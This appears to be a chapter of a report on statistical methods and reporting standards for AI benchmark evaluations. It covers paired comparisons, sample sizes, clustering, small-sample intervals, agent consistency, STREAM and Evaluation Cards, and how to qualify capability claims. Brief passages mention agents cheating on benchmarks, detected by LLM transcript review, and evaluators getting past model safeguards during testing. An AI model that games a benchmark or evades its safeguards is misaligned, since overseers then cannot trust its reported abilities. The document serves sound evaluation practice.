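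Pairing helps because both models find many of the same items hard. If an unusually hard item happens to be in the benchmark, it lowers both scores and leaves the gap alone. Here the correlation r between the two models' results is about 0.62. A developer who doesn't want to publish every answer can publish r instead, and readers can calculate the paired standard error from it:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

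Someone who has only the two scores has to use the wider interval.

A sign test is a simple check on the result. If A and B were equally good, each of the 18 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time. So B's lead is weak evidence that B is better. The result doesn't show that the models are equal either, since the interval also includes a lead of 7 points.

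### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equal models. The number of items this takes is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the item-by-item differences and δ is the gap they want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With v = 0.090 and δ = 0.030, as in the example, n is about 770. Without pairing it would be about 2,000.

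With 198 items, a true gap of 3 points would produce a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time. The true gap would have to be at least 6 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Low power also exaggerates the leads that reach significance. An observed gap has to be about 4.2 points to be significant, so if B's true lead is 3 points, every significant lead for B overstates it.

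Miller advises that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, but Miller's stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the figure to about 730. The advice is still reasonable for questions that are cheap to run, but few evaluators could afford 1,000 agent tasks that take hours each.

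The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using a power analysis to choose the number of items. The variance isn't known before the run, but evaluators can estimate it from earlier results for two similar models. If the benchmark is too small for the comparison, they can skip the run and save the money, or look for a larger benchmark.

### Repeated runs and two kinds of accuracy

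Part of the variance in a benchmark score comes from which items are in the benchmark, and part from the model's inconsistency on each item. Running every item several times and averaging reduces only the second part. Miller gives an example in which a model's chances of success on the items are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with one answer per item, two answers reduce the total variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

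How much the remaining variance matters depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, as described earlier. Uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes only from the model's inconsistency, because the items are fixed, while uncertainty in generalized accuracy also comes from the choice of items.

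Suppose model A always solves 148 of the 198 items, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 40 half the time. On average it gets 168 right. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Runs per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Twenty runs measure A's performance on these items almost perfectly, but they estimate its performance on similar items only slightly better than five runs do. Evaluators should average the runs for each item, then calculate the standard error across the 198 averages. If they treated five runs as 990 independent answers, they would get a standard error of 1.1 points for generalized accuracy, about half the true figure.

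Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false item right. At temperature zero it always picks its most likely answer, so the 60% becomes 100%, and a 40% chance on another item becomes 0%. The chance of a correct answer then varies more between items, and the average score can also change.

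### What NIST found with 22 models

NIST tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU. It compared the usual formulas with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other fields use widely but AI evaluators rarely do. A basic version looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the item

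Here p is the chance that the AI model gets the item right. The logarithm on the left turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit, so the equation can never predict a score above 100%. The abilities are fixed numbers to estimate. The difficulties are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, whose spread must also be estimated. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random parts.

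An AI model with an ability of 1.7 has an 85% chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty. Its chance is 43% on an item with a difficulty of 2 and 98% on one with a difficulty of −2. These three chances average 75%, which is below the 85% for the average item. Evaluators therefore have to average the chances over the whole range of difficulties to get generalized accuracy.

On GPQA Diamond, all the methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. The simple formula's intervals were too wide for benchmark accuracy. They were valid for generalized accuracy, though repeated runs narrowed them and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, the claim that one model "scored higher" would be correct for the benchmark's questions but might not hold for new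 ones.

The method also estimates how difficult each item is for the models. Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties, perhaps because different questions are hard for people and for models, or because the labels are wrong.

Two tasks with the same average score can differ in how much models' answers vary from run to run. In BIG-Bench Hard, models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Models tended to get each penguin question consistently right or consistently wrong. Their answers to the same Formal Fallacies question varied more, so additional runs would improve the estimate more for that task.

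The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The basic equation above assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve and that the same items are hard for all models. The second assumption fails if one model has memorised some of the answers. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and that doing so may also reveal problems with the benchmark. For a single model on a few hundred right-or-wrong items, the simple formula is easier to explain and usually good enough.

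### When more items do not help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a larger mixed model to study 30,859 attempts by agents on 22 benchmarks. Their model has separate terms for the AI model, the task and the scaffold, and for how well particular models suit particular tasks and scaffolds. From the variance of each term they calculated how reliably a benchmark ranks models:

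reliability = M / (M + MS/s + MT/t + R/(s × t))

M is the variance between models, MS is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, MT is the equivalent for tasks, and R is the remaining variance. The benchmark uses s scaffolds and t tasks. A reliability of 1 means the ranking contains no noise.

Adding tasks shrinks only the last two terms. If MS is as large as M and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. Hardy and colleagues found many such cases. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. Adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

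Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Even then, the order of many neighbouring models was close to random. The figures for individual benchmarks are rough, because most of the nine had results for only two scaffolds. A software company that has already chosen its scaffold can largely ignore the problem, since it wants to rank the combinations of model and scaffold it could buy.

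### Whether the items are a random sample

The formulas for generalized accuracy assume that a benchmark's questions are a random sample, which is true of few benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, for example, includes only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. There is also no list of all graduate-level science questions to sample from.

Evaluators can avoid the assumption by claiming only accuracy on this benchmark, though hardly anyone cares about its 198 questions for their own sake. If A and B each gave the same answers on every run, B's six-item lead on the benchmark would have no sampling error.

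Hardy and colleagues treat the tasks as draws from the process that produced them, with the same kind of writers, sources and grading. The interval then applies to a new set of tasks the same team might have built. This is a reasonable reading of most published error bars if the team didn't change its method halfway. The interval doesn't extend to real work, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge.

A third option is to take a real random sample. The company could list every bug report from the past two years, say 1,000, and draw 200 by lottery. Sampling a fifth of the list multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 200/1,000) = 0.89. If the company tested all 1,000, the standard error for that list would be zero, though next year's bugs might still be different.

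Biased selection shifts the score itself. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) simulated drawing small tests from SWE-bench Verified by first picking software projects at random and then picking tasks within them. The benchmark's largest projects supply far more tasks than its smallest, so this method gave the small projects too much weight. The average score was 3 to 4 points below the full-benchmark score.

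When a benchmark's items aren't a random sample, the standard error is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. A gap between two models' scores that is smaller than its sampling error doesn't support a claim about how the models compare on similar items, and even a larger gap may come from the choice of items.

### Items that belong together

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each item's score, adds up the results within each group to get a total G, and calculates

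SE = √(sum of all G²) / n

If the errors in a group tend to go the same way, they add up to a large total, which makes the clustered standard error large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the simple one. It was only 10% larger than the simple one on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage.

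A simpler formula is useful for planning. If each group has m items and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 198 items came in 66 groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor would be 1.6, so the benchmark would be as precise as one with 124 independent items, and A's standard error would rise from 2.5 to 3.2 points.

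Qiu tested this idea on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each grade-school maths problem from a template. The score on 100 problems from 100 templates typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. When the 100 problems were ten versions of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The 95% intervals from the simple formula stayed about equally wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

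Tasks from the same software project resemble each other much less than versions of the same maths problem do. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation within projects was only about 0.04, but even a weak correlation matters when many tasks come from the same project. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered methods fail when there are very few groups. Qiu resampled whole projects to estimate the uncertainty, and with two projects the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ. Qiu instead takes the correlation within projects from earlier results. Ten public submissions to SWE-bench Verified were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new submission to within 3%, as long as the test covered at least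 two projects. The correction worked much less well for pass@16, so it needs a separate check for that kind of score.

### Small samples

The 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied to Miller that many new benchmarks are too small to rely on it. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3 to 100 items and a known true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often with fewer.

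The formula clearly fails for scores near 100%. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty about the model's true success rate. If the model solves 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

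"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" equally recommends two 95% intervals for a model's accuracy, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. With c correct answers and w wrong ones, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and w + 1, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Both methods take a line or two of code. For small paired comparisons and clustered items, only the paper's Bayesian methods were accurate, and these take more work.

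For model A on 198 items, the Wilson interval is 79.2% to 89.2%. Both ends are within a percentage point of the simple interval's, so the choice of method hardly matters there. Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how many items are enough for the simple formula to be safe. Since the Wilson interval is also accurate for large samples, evaluators may as well use it for every score.

### What a held-out quarter can show

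The three-way split described in the previous section reserves 20–30% of the items for the final score. A quarter of 198 items is about 50. If the model scores around 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50) = 0.05, so the interval is roughly plus or minus 10 points. With the same rate of disagreement between A and B as before, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. If A is as inconsistent as in the earlier table, even unlimited repeated runs would only narrow the interval to about plus or minus 8 points.

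The Network's percentages are only a rule of thumb, so the simplest remedy is a smaller tuning set. With 30 items for tuning and 168 for the final score, the interval is about plus or minus 5.4 points. Thirty items are enough to show that a prompt causes formatting errors, but too few to choose between two good prompts.

Tuning on questions outside the test set is even better. GPQA has 250 questions outside the Diamond subset, in the same format and from the same three sciences. An evaluator could tune on those and keep all 198 Diamond questions for the final score. The two sets differ a little, but a good answer format should work for both.

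Evaluators without spare items can split the benchmark into four parts, tune the prompt on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. All 198 items then contribute to the score, and no item is used to tune the prompt it is tested with. This takes up to four times as much tuning, and the result describes the tuning method, since each part may end up with a different prompt. The standard error is only approximate because the four tuning sets overlap. If none of this is practical, the evaluator can write down one sensible protocol in advance and run it on everything. That may understate what the model can do, but it doesn't inflate the score.

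The software company can avoid this problem more easily because it gets new bug reports every week. It can tune on old reports and test on later ones.

### Many comparisons and the best run

A 5% risk of a false finding applies to each comparison. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about 12 pairs would appear to differ significantly. Reporting only those 12 would make the models seem to have a ranking.

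The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It makes even one false finding unlikely but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With five comparisons, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, in that order. The evaluator finds the last p-value within its limit, then reports that difference and all those earlier in the list.

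Suppose the five p-values are 0.4%, 1.2%, 2.8%, 4.5% and 30%. Four results would count as significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg, and one with Bonferroni, which uses a limit of 1% for all five.

Either correction works only if the evaluator counts every comparison. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how conditions such as web search affect models' answers, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to a set of primary tests, labelled the rest exploratory, and reported the exploratory p-values uncorrected. This division is sensible as long as the evaluator makes it before seeing the results.

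Reporting the best of several runs causes a similar error. In the earlier example, A's score on the same 198 items varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The best of five runs would be about 1.9 points above A's true average, and the best of ten about 2.5 points. A's developer could erase more than half of B's lead this way without changing the model. Deciding on the number of runs in advance and publishing the average of all of them avoids this error.

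### What averages hide

An agent that solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time has the same average score as one with a 60% chance of solving each task. A company can give the first agent only the work it can do, but the second may fail at any task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure this and other differences that an average hides. Their first version covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and the conference version covers 15 models.

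They ran every task five times on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The other was τ-bench's airline service desk, where they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. For each task they took the share of successful runs, q, and calculated

consistency = (2q − 1)²

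An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give a consistency of 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent's overall consistency is the average over all tasks.

Consistency was low or modest for all the models, and newer ones were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a score that combines consistency with robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

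Five runs per task are too few for the formula to be accurate. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has a true consistency of 0.04, but luck makes some tasks look more one-sided than they are, and with five runs the formula gives 0.23 on average. Multiplying q(1 − q) by 5/4 removes this bias:

corrected consistency = 1 − 4 × (5/4) × q(1 − q)

The correction would make the least consistent agents look worse than they do in the study, so it doesn't weaken the finding that consistency is low. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes another way to get more out of a few runs, which is to fit a curve to the success rates across tasks. Its estimates from five runs per task closely followed results from 80.

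Consistency also depends partly on accuracy, although the Princeton team presents its consistency measures as independent of it. An agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and so is one that solves none. Consistency is therefore most useful for comparing agents with similar scores.

The researchers also varied the conditions. Most agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool returning an error, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models gave more accurate estimates of how often they succeed. On GAIA, however, they were no better than older models at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check.

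These findings come from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A sample of 26 tasks is also small, so a score of 60% has a standard error of almost 10 points. The general pattern across 15 models is more convincing than any comparison between two of them.

Rabanser and colleagues kept harmful errors out of the combined score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the rest of the time. How much these failures matter depends on whether someone checks the work. A model that fails unpredictably one time in ten can still save a lot of time if a programmer reviews every fix, but if the fixes go straight into the product, the company has to plan for the failures.

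## Reporting the evaluation and wording the claim

A careful test is of little use to someone who sees only the headline score, so evaluators also have to publish enough detail for others to interpret the result and, ideally, repeat the test. Then they have to word the claim so that it doesn't go beyond the evidence. Developers usually publish the details in a model report (also called a model card or system card) released with a new model.

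### What a reader needs

The list below draws mainly on two sources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), covers evaluations in general.

| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
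| Purpose and construct | The question behind the test, the definition of the ability, what that definition excludes, and which scores would count for or against the claim |
| Items | Their number, source, date, language and format, how the evaluator chose them, who checked the answers, whether they are public, and a sample item |
| Protocol | The exact model version, provider, prompts, settings, tools, scaffold, limits, attempts, safeguards, tuning effort and grading method |
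| Analysis | The statistic and the reason for choosing it, the number of runs, the method for calculating uncertainty, all comparisons made, and any runs left out |
| Results | Scores with intervals, results under other conditions, human or other comparison scores with their dates, and item-level results where possible |
| Limitations and conflicts of interest | Known faults and their likely effect on the score, untested conditions, disagreements about the interpretation, who paid, and ties to the developer |

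The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that the definition of the construct (what the test is meant to measure) limits what anyone can claim from the result. If a report omits this definition, readers will probably guess the construct from the benchmark's name. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state which scores would be evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose these thresholds before the test. A developer that sets the thresholds afterwards can find a reassuring interpretation for almost any score. In one of their invented examples, a developer tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills.

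Readers need a description of the test items because even a change of format can alter the finding. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about problems in laboratory procedures. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single right answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that the test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The questions also changed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

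Without the protocol, nobody can repeat the test or work out whether a low score comes from the model or the set-up. The exact version matters because developers sometimes test an earlier version than the one they release. Readers also can't guess how safeguards affect scores. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two tests with its safeguards than without them.

If the report doesn't explain the analysis, a reader can mistake an exceptional run for a typical one. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% but scores 68.8% in its best run. A buyer mostly needs the average, but someone assessing a weapons risk also needs the maximum, because one dangerous answer may be enough.

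Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The researchers acknowledge that even this comparison is flawed, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and the model took the easier one.

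A limitation helps readers only if it is specific. If a report states that maintainers would have rejected 6 of a sample of 40 passing fixes, readers can infer that the score is probably too high, and roughly by how much. They can't infer this from "Benchmarks may not reflect real-world performance", which is true of every benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report how long their staff had to consider the results, because staff had only days or hours before some past releases.

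Every test involves judgement calls, and a reader who knows of a conflict of interest can check the ones that would favour the developer. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. *Audit Cards*, an earlier proposal from 2025, also covers how much access the evaluator had to the model. An outsider who could only send prompts may have missed abilities that the developer's staff could bring out.

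### STREAM: a checklist for model reports

McCaslin and colleagues turned their list into a marking scheme, STREAM, with 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion they describe a minimum answer, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth one point, and supply model wording. The scheme is meant for developers writing reports and outsiders marking them. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

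Information counts only if it is in the model report itself. If human scores appear only in the benchmark's original paper, the developer gets no credit for them, because readers should not have to assemble the evidence from several places. The marks also measure only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough detail to find the flaws.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which leaves 23 to compare. The o3 report met at least the minimum for 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

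The companies could improve their reports a good deal just by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one met the criterion fully. For the virology test, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. No report met the minimum for the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

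All three reports came out before STREAM, so the marks don't show whether developers ignored it. The reports are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But they chose companies that were already among the most open, so other companies' reports at the time were probably worse. The three markers had all helped write STREAM, and some judgements were subjective, though they invited the companies to object.

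### Evaluation Cards: collecting what is already public

Somebody has to fill in a checklist, and evaluators have not widely adopted earlier ones. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) therefore built a system that gathers details from public sources. It combines automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, a shared database of results called Every Eval Ever, and catalogues of models. To decide what a record should contain, they reviewed 52 papers and interviewed about a dozen evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

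The software first matches each score to a specific test. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" turns out to refer to accuracy on one part of a benchmark called MATH-500, in results from Artificial Analysis. The software then attaches four kinds of information:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes the basic settings for repeating the test, such as the temperature and maximum output length.
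- **Completeness:** how many of 28 documentation fields have an entry for the benchmark.
- **Provenance:** who reported the score, and whether they also developed the model.
- **Comparability:** whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% between set-ups or reporters.

Researchers can see exactly which settings are missing, while policy staff get a plain-language warning. There is no overall grade, unlike in STREAM.

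In June 2026 the system held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

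These figures describe only what is in the database, which may omit information that evaluators published, such as a setting in a developer's report. The problem is clearest for completeness, where the median benchmark scored 10.7%, or three fields out of 28. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the generated descriptions, so the median benchmark almost certainly had none. The median score is therefore weak evidence of how well benchmark creators document their work.

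For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric. The 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, which may explain some of these differences. Even so, they are a good reason not to build a ranking from different organisations' scores.

The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, asks developers to fill some of the gaps by adding details such as the reasoning budget and the version of the testing software. It also lets anyone propose a correction to a record.

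### Publishing item-level results and transcripts

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish a record of each test item, with the original text, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its reply and the score. The researchers built an archive called OpenEval to show that this is feasible. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, although some datasets have results from only 11 models.

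With these records, a reader can do the paired comparison from the previous section, or recalculate a score using only the items relevant to their work. They can also check claims about the benchmark itself. For example, MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder and less noisy than MMLU. In the archive's data, a smaller share of its items than of MMLU's failed to separate strong models from weak ones, which fits the aim of reducing noise. But many of its items were already very easy for the 72 recent models in the sample. A single average score would not show either result.

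For agents, the equivalent record is the log of each run, also called a transcript. Kirgis and colleagues note that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish logs. They recommend including the grader's instructions and decision, since the grading may be at fault. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used logs to find a major bug in a τ-bench scaffold and removed that scaffold's results from its analysis. Princeton University's comment on NIST's draft guidance reports that the models' most common violation in τ-bench transcripts was charging or refunding customers the wrong amount. Two agents with the same score could differ greatly in how often they make this error.

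When transcripts are public, readers can have an LLM search them for cheating, using their own definition of it. Evaluators do the same with their own logs. NIST, for example, gives several LLMs the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each LLM rates from 1 to 10 how confident it is that the agent cheated, and NIST has reported cases where the ratings averaged at least 5.

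The main practical objection is the extra work for evaluators, who have to convert, check and upload the models' responses. They don't need to run the models again, because they already have the responses. Maintaining the shared archive also takes continuing effort, as its creators acknowledge.

Raw records can't replace a written report, because a reader can't tell from ten million responses why a developer thinks a test is relevant to bioweapons or what it decided based on the results. STREAM is strongest on those points. A buyer comparing dozens of models would find Evaluation Cards more convenient than either STREAM or raw records. Someone who suspects that a score is wrong will usually need the item-level data.

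### What evaluators cannot publish

Some details of an evaluation would help an attacker. Test items about weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a full account of how evaluators got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer, who needs to know the weaknesses to fix them. In public reports, evaluators can describe how they built and checked the dataset and include artificial examples that resemble the real items.

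Another substitute is a real test item with the dangerous parts blacked out. An example from McCaslin and colleagues hides the pathogen and the method, but shows that the task has four parts and is about average in difficulty for the test. Even this much detail would have helped readers of the Claude Opus 4 report, which included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed and colleagues could not tell whether these questions required recall of facts or the ability to plan.

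Developers may also want to keep their elicitation methods secret because they are commercially valuable. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body and the model report includes a statement from that body. This is better than disclosing nothing, but readers have to trust the reviewer because they can't check the details themselves. They therefore need to know who the reviewer was, what it saw and whether the developer paid it, not just that an outside expert approved the methods.

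Private test items raise a different problem, because publishing them could lead to contamination. Besides the answers mentioned earlier (delayed or restricted release, and easier detection of leaks), *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that a standard list of known items would make it easier for developers to filter them out of their training data.

The filtering argument is the weakest because it relies on developers to do the filtering. ISED also warns that developers can use published items to generate similar training data, so evaluators have to withhold a large share of the items to reduce the risk substantially. If evaluators choose the withheld items at random, they can also use them to check for contamination, because a model that does much better on the published items has probably trained on them or on similar data.

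Delaying the release avoids more of the risk, since many benchmarks lose their value within a few years anyway. But outsiders cannot check the scores while people are still using them. Evaluators can partly fix this by immediately publishing a table that identifies each item by number, without its text, and shows which models got it right. This is enough for paired comparisons and for finding items on which strong models do worse than weak ones.

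### Turning an overclaim into a qualified claim

Suppose the software company tuned its set-up on old bug reports and then gave model A 150 newer ones. Its maintainers reviewed the fixes without knowing who wrote them, and accepted 93. They also accepted 41 of 50 human fixes for other bugs from the same period. A manager wants to announce that "Model A can repair software as well as a professional programmer."

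The company can turn this into a qualified claim by adding the conditions, then the uncertainty, then the scope:

1. **Conditions:** "With the bug report, the code and one two-hour attempt at each bug, model A wrote fixes that maintainers accepted for 93 of 150 bugs (62%). They accepted 41 of 50 human fixes (82%)."
2. **Uncertainty:** "On similar bugs, we estimate that maintainers would accept 62% of model A's fixes (95% interval 54% to 69%). That is 20 points below the rate for human fixes (95% interval 7 to 33 points)."
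3. **Scope:** "These results are for small bugs in one Java product. We did not test new features or security faults. Maintainers reviewed every fix, so the results do not show that model A can work without review."

Adding the conditions replaces "can repair software" with an observed result. The comparison with a professional is false. The full report should also give the model version, scaffold and settings. The intervals account for sampling error but not for other sources of error, such as unusually strict maintainers. The whole interval for model A is above 50%, so the results do support the company's original claim that maintainers would accept at least half of its fixes.

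The scope only has to list the untested conditions that a reader might otherwise assume the claim covers. Whether a person will check the work is usually worth including, as Princeton University recommends. Princeton also warns against presenting a single run as proof of reliable ability. Model A had one attempt at each bug, so the company doesn't know whether the model would fix the same 93 bugs again.

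The three parts together are too long for a headline, but readers may never see a caveat that appears only in an appendix. A short version should therefore keep the most important limits, as in "Maintainers accepted 62% of model A's fixes for small Java bugs, compared with 82% of human fixes." This is less exciting than the manager's sentence but more useful to a customer. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance also advises organisations to qualify their claims.

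### Claims that are too weak

Evaluators can also claim too little for a model. Suppose the company gives model A 40 programs with known security flaws, and the model finds the flaw in 3. "Model A cannot find security flaws" would be a strong claim about what the model is unable to do, even though it sounds cautious. The evaluators see in the logs that model A refused 14 of the tasks and that a missing tool stopped it on 9 others, so it had a fair attempt at only 17. A better statement would be: "With safeguards on and one attempt per program, model A found 3 of 40 flaws. Refusals and a missing tool prevented 23 attempts, so this result may greatly understate its ability."

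Scoring errors can have the same effect. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

A low score on an easy test is especially good evidence of inability, because a model that fails the easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one. The report should also describe the elicitation, for example: "Two specialists spent 80 hours on prompts and tools, with safeguards off and 50 attempts per task, and model A solved none of the 40 tasks." Even then, "we found no set-up in which model A could do this" is more accurate than "model A cannot do this".

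The claim also needs a date, because people often find better ways to use a model after its release. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how much performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model. Developers benefit from a low score on a dangerous ability, so readers should check the elicitation as carefully as they would check a high score in an advertisement.

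## Checking a claim that someone else has published

Most readers meet a capability claim as one sentence with a number in it. The details they need to judge it, if the company has published them, are in a footnote, a model report or the benchmark's own documentation. A reader can ask seven questions, in this order:

1. Which version of the model got the score, and can customers use that version?
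2. Which items did it answer? One benchmark name may cover several editions and subsets.
3. What were the settings, including tools, attempts, safeguards and the method of grading?
4. Who ran the test, and who paid for it?
5. What did they leave out?
6. How large is the uncertainty? If the company gives no interval, √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a rough minimum for the standard error.
7. Does the sentence go beyond the test?

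Checking in this order saves time. The reader can stop checking if two scores come from different items or settings, because estimating each score more precisely would not make them comparable.

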